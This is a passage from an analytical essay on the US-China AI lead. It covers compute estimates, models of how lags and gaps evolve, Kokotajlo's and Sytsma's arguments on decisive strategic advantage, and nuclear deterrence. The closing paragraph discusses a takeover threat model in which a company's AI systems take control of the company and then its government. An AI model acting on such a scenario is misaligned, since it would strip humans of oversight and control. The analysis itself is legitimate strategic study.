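The American lead is much larger when measured in hardware. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that its working buildings had as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older American model that analysts use as a common unit. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, used that count to estimate the servers' electrical power, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate how many chips of each type were inside.

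That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of the range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

One site may not be representative, but national figures also show a wide gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, because Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips. American export controls limit Huawei's access to the equipment it would need to catch up.

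According to Bogaart and colleagues' figures, the amount of AI computing power added worldwide each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually. If Nvidia's output has grown at that rate, it was one twenty-fifth of its current level about three and a half years ago, so the ratio of 25 puts Huawei's hardware about that far behind. This lag is about 14 times as long as the three-month software lag that Raschka measured.

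China has partly avoided the bottleneck by renting computing power abroad. In 2026, Chinese companies have remote access to foreign data centers with the computing power of about 1 million H100s, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized by the Russian outlet ServerNews (2026). That is more than 12 times the capacity of Horinger and nearly that of Colossus 2. The report forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it appeared in October, before the United States moved against renting.

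Chinese models can be only months behind because a follower needs fewer chips than the leader. It can skip the experiments that failed for others, and training methods improve, so reaching last year's level takes less computing each year. Chips matter more after training. If two countries had the same model and one had 25 times as many chips, it could run about 25 times as many copies at once to write software or look for flaws in the other's networks. Britain had a similar advantage in 1909, when Germany had copied the dreadnought's guns but could not match Britain's number of ships.

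### Why a short lag can hide a growing gap

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a lead of three months in AI may be important, even though the lags for modern weapons were 3 to 34 years. He starts from AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that progress with advanced AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thinks that in the last 300 years, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world, and he imagines the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years should give the same advantage, and if it is 100 times faster, about 4 months should be enough.

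Nobody got 30 years ahead of every rival during the Industrial Revolution, because inventions leaked. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad. Kokotajlo expects leaks to matter less with AI, because spies would still be people infiltrating human organizations, so they would not become 10 to 100 times faster, and because one company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to take over the world if progress followed Christiano's forecast.

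Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compares two identical cars speeding up on a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, the lead in seconds shrinks, as it would if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

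A simple model shows how the two kinds of lead can differ. Suppose the leader's capability grows by g units a month. The follower gains a units a month from its own work and also copies a share d of the gap each month. The gap stops changing when copying removes as much as the leader's extra speed adds, which happens at

gap = (g − a)/d

The time lag is how long the leader takes to cover that gap:

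lag = (1 − a/g)/d

The numbers in the table's first row are invented to give a lag like the one Raschka measured.

| Situation | g | a | d | Gap in units | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 months |
| Leader blocks half the copying | 1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 months |
| Both work ten times as fast | 10 | 7 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 months |
| Both work and copy ten times as fast | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 days |
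| Only the leader works ten times as fast | 10 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 93 | 9.3 months |

If both sides work ten times as fast but the share they copy each month stays the same, the lag is still three months, but those three months contain as much progress as 30 months did before. This part of Kokotajlo's argument still holds after his correction. If copying also speeds up tenfold, the lead contains no more progress than it did before.

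The lag is also a bad guide while progress is accelerating. In the third row, the gap grows gradually toward 30 units. The lag falls to about 12 days within two weeks of the speedup, because the leader now covers the old gap of 3 units so quickly. It then climbs back to about two months by the end of the first year, when the gap reaches 22 units. An official who watched only the lag would conclude during those first weeks that the rival had almost caught up.

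The model favors the follower in one respect. It has the follower copy a fixed share of the gap each month, so a follower ten times as far behind copies ten times as much. That is reasonable for stolen weights, since a file contains all of the leader's progress however large the gap, but less reasonable for spies who pass on ideas one at a time. If the follower could never copy more than 0.3 units a month, the amount it copies in the first row, the gap would grow without limit after the tenfold speedup, by 2.7 units every month.

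Stealing the weights once would close the gap only temporarily. In the model, half of the usual gap returns within seven months, whether progress is slow or fast. The follower would have to keep stealing to stay level. Faster progress makes each theft more valuable, so both spying and security would be worth more money.

### When a lead feeds itself

The gap model assumes that being ahead does not make the leader faster, but it might if the best AI models help their owner build better ones. Suppose each unit of the gap adds k to the leader's monthly speed. The gap then settles at (g − a)/(d − k) if k is smaller than d, and otherwise grows without limit. With the numbers in the first row, a k of 0.05 doubles the gap to 6 units, and a k of 0.1 or more makes it grow indefinitely.

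Sytsma, in a model for RAND, looks for the same kind of threshold in competition between two economies. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, and hardware. Better AI gets more use, use produces experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more chips. Imitation tends to narrow all three gaps. If the reinforcing effects are stronger than imitation and the leader keeps pulling away, Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage.

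Suppose chips are plentiful and better AI does not directly speed up its own improvement. The leader still pulls away if

βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens its use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close on their own. If both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04, so β and ρ each need to be only a little above 0.2. When chips are scarce, a different loop can become the main one, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware that the follower cannot afford.

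Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these effects, and the leader kept pulling away in nearly 80 percent of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of simulations, depending on the length of the initial advantage and the speed of investment. Of these extreme cases, 96 percent included AI that sped up its own improvement.

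The 80 percent depends on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so it is not a probability. The simulations drew the strength of AI's self-improvement evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in five-eighths of them a technological lead was self-reinforcing from the start. The follower probably caught up in more than half of the rest. Sytsma got the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that only the leader automates AI research. With a rival three to seven months behind, that assumption might hold for less than a year, although a lot could happen in that time if progress were fast enough.

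Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response, which cut the leader's access to chips and slowed its research, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the extreme cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it. The figures don't account for alliances or failures to control the AI, and they depend on the assumption that AI can replace all human labor. Still, they suggest that a government should watch whether AI is speeding up AI research at least as closely as it watches the lag.

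### What a decisive advantage would require

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. No monopoly in the eight cases came close to providing one. During the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin.

Kokotajlo's premise that a 30-year lead would be enough is therefore open to doubt. The Germany of 1939 would have had better tanks and aircraft than anyone in 1910, but it would have needed fuel and spare parts that the world of 1910 could not supply. The United States has been about three decades ahead in stealth aircraft, which gave it command of the air over Iraq and Serbia but did not let it come close to dominating Russia or China. This is only partial evidence against Kokotajlo, because he has in mind a lead in every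 technology. A gap ten times as large also need not give ten times the advantage in war. For example, cutting an aircraft's radar reflection tenfold shortens the range at which radar detects it by less than half.

A state would also have to put its AI to military use before its rival caught up. If an army takes two years to adopt a new model, a rival that is three months behind in research but adopts the same model in 21 months will have it in service on the same day. Slow adoption is the strongest reason to think that AI leads will be too short to be decisive, because even the longest estimate of the current lag, 18 months, is less time than most large military reforms take.

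Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they need no factories or new regiments. The defenders who had Claude Mythos Preview found their 10,000 vulnerabilities within the five months before a rival model appeared, and an attacker with the same lead could have used it to break into networks. AI might also speed up adoption, but it is less clear whether it can do much about generals who prefer the weapons they already have.

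Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. A country facing defeat could threaten to destroy its enemy's cities, so the leader would need a way to stop nearly every warhead. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and a surprise attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is about 5 percent. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.96 percent chance of destroying each one.

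That calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. An attack on the command network could in principle keep all of them from launching, and AI is getting good at finding flaws in such networks. But the attacker could not test the method in advance without revealing it. A leading country would have to be very confident in its AI, or very reckless, to risk its own cities on an untried attack. The rival might also strike first if it believed it was about to lose the ability to retaliate, so even an apparent lead is dangerous to both countries.

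Who holds the lead matters too. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo answers that a company could take control of its government without fighting it, through lobbying and political campaigns that use advanced AI. He usually imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken control of the company. Nuclear deterrence and slow armies would be little protection against a takeover from inside. We cannot estimate how likely such a takeover is from the eight cases, because in all of them a state held the weapon and the danger came from another state.
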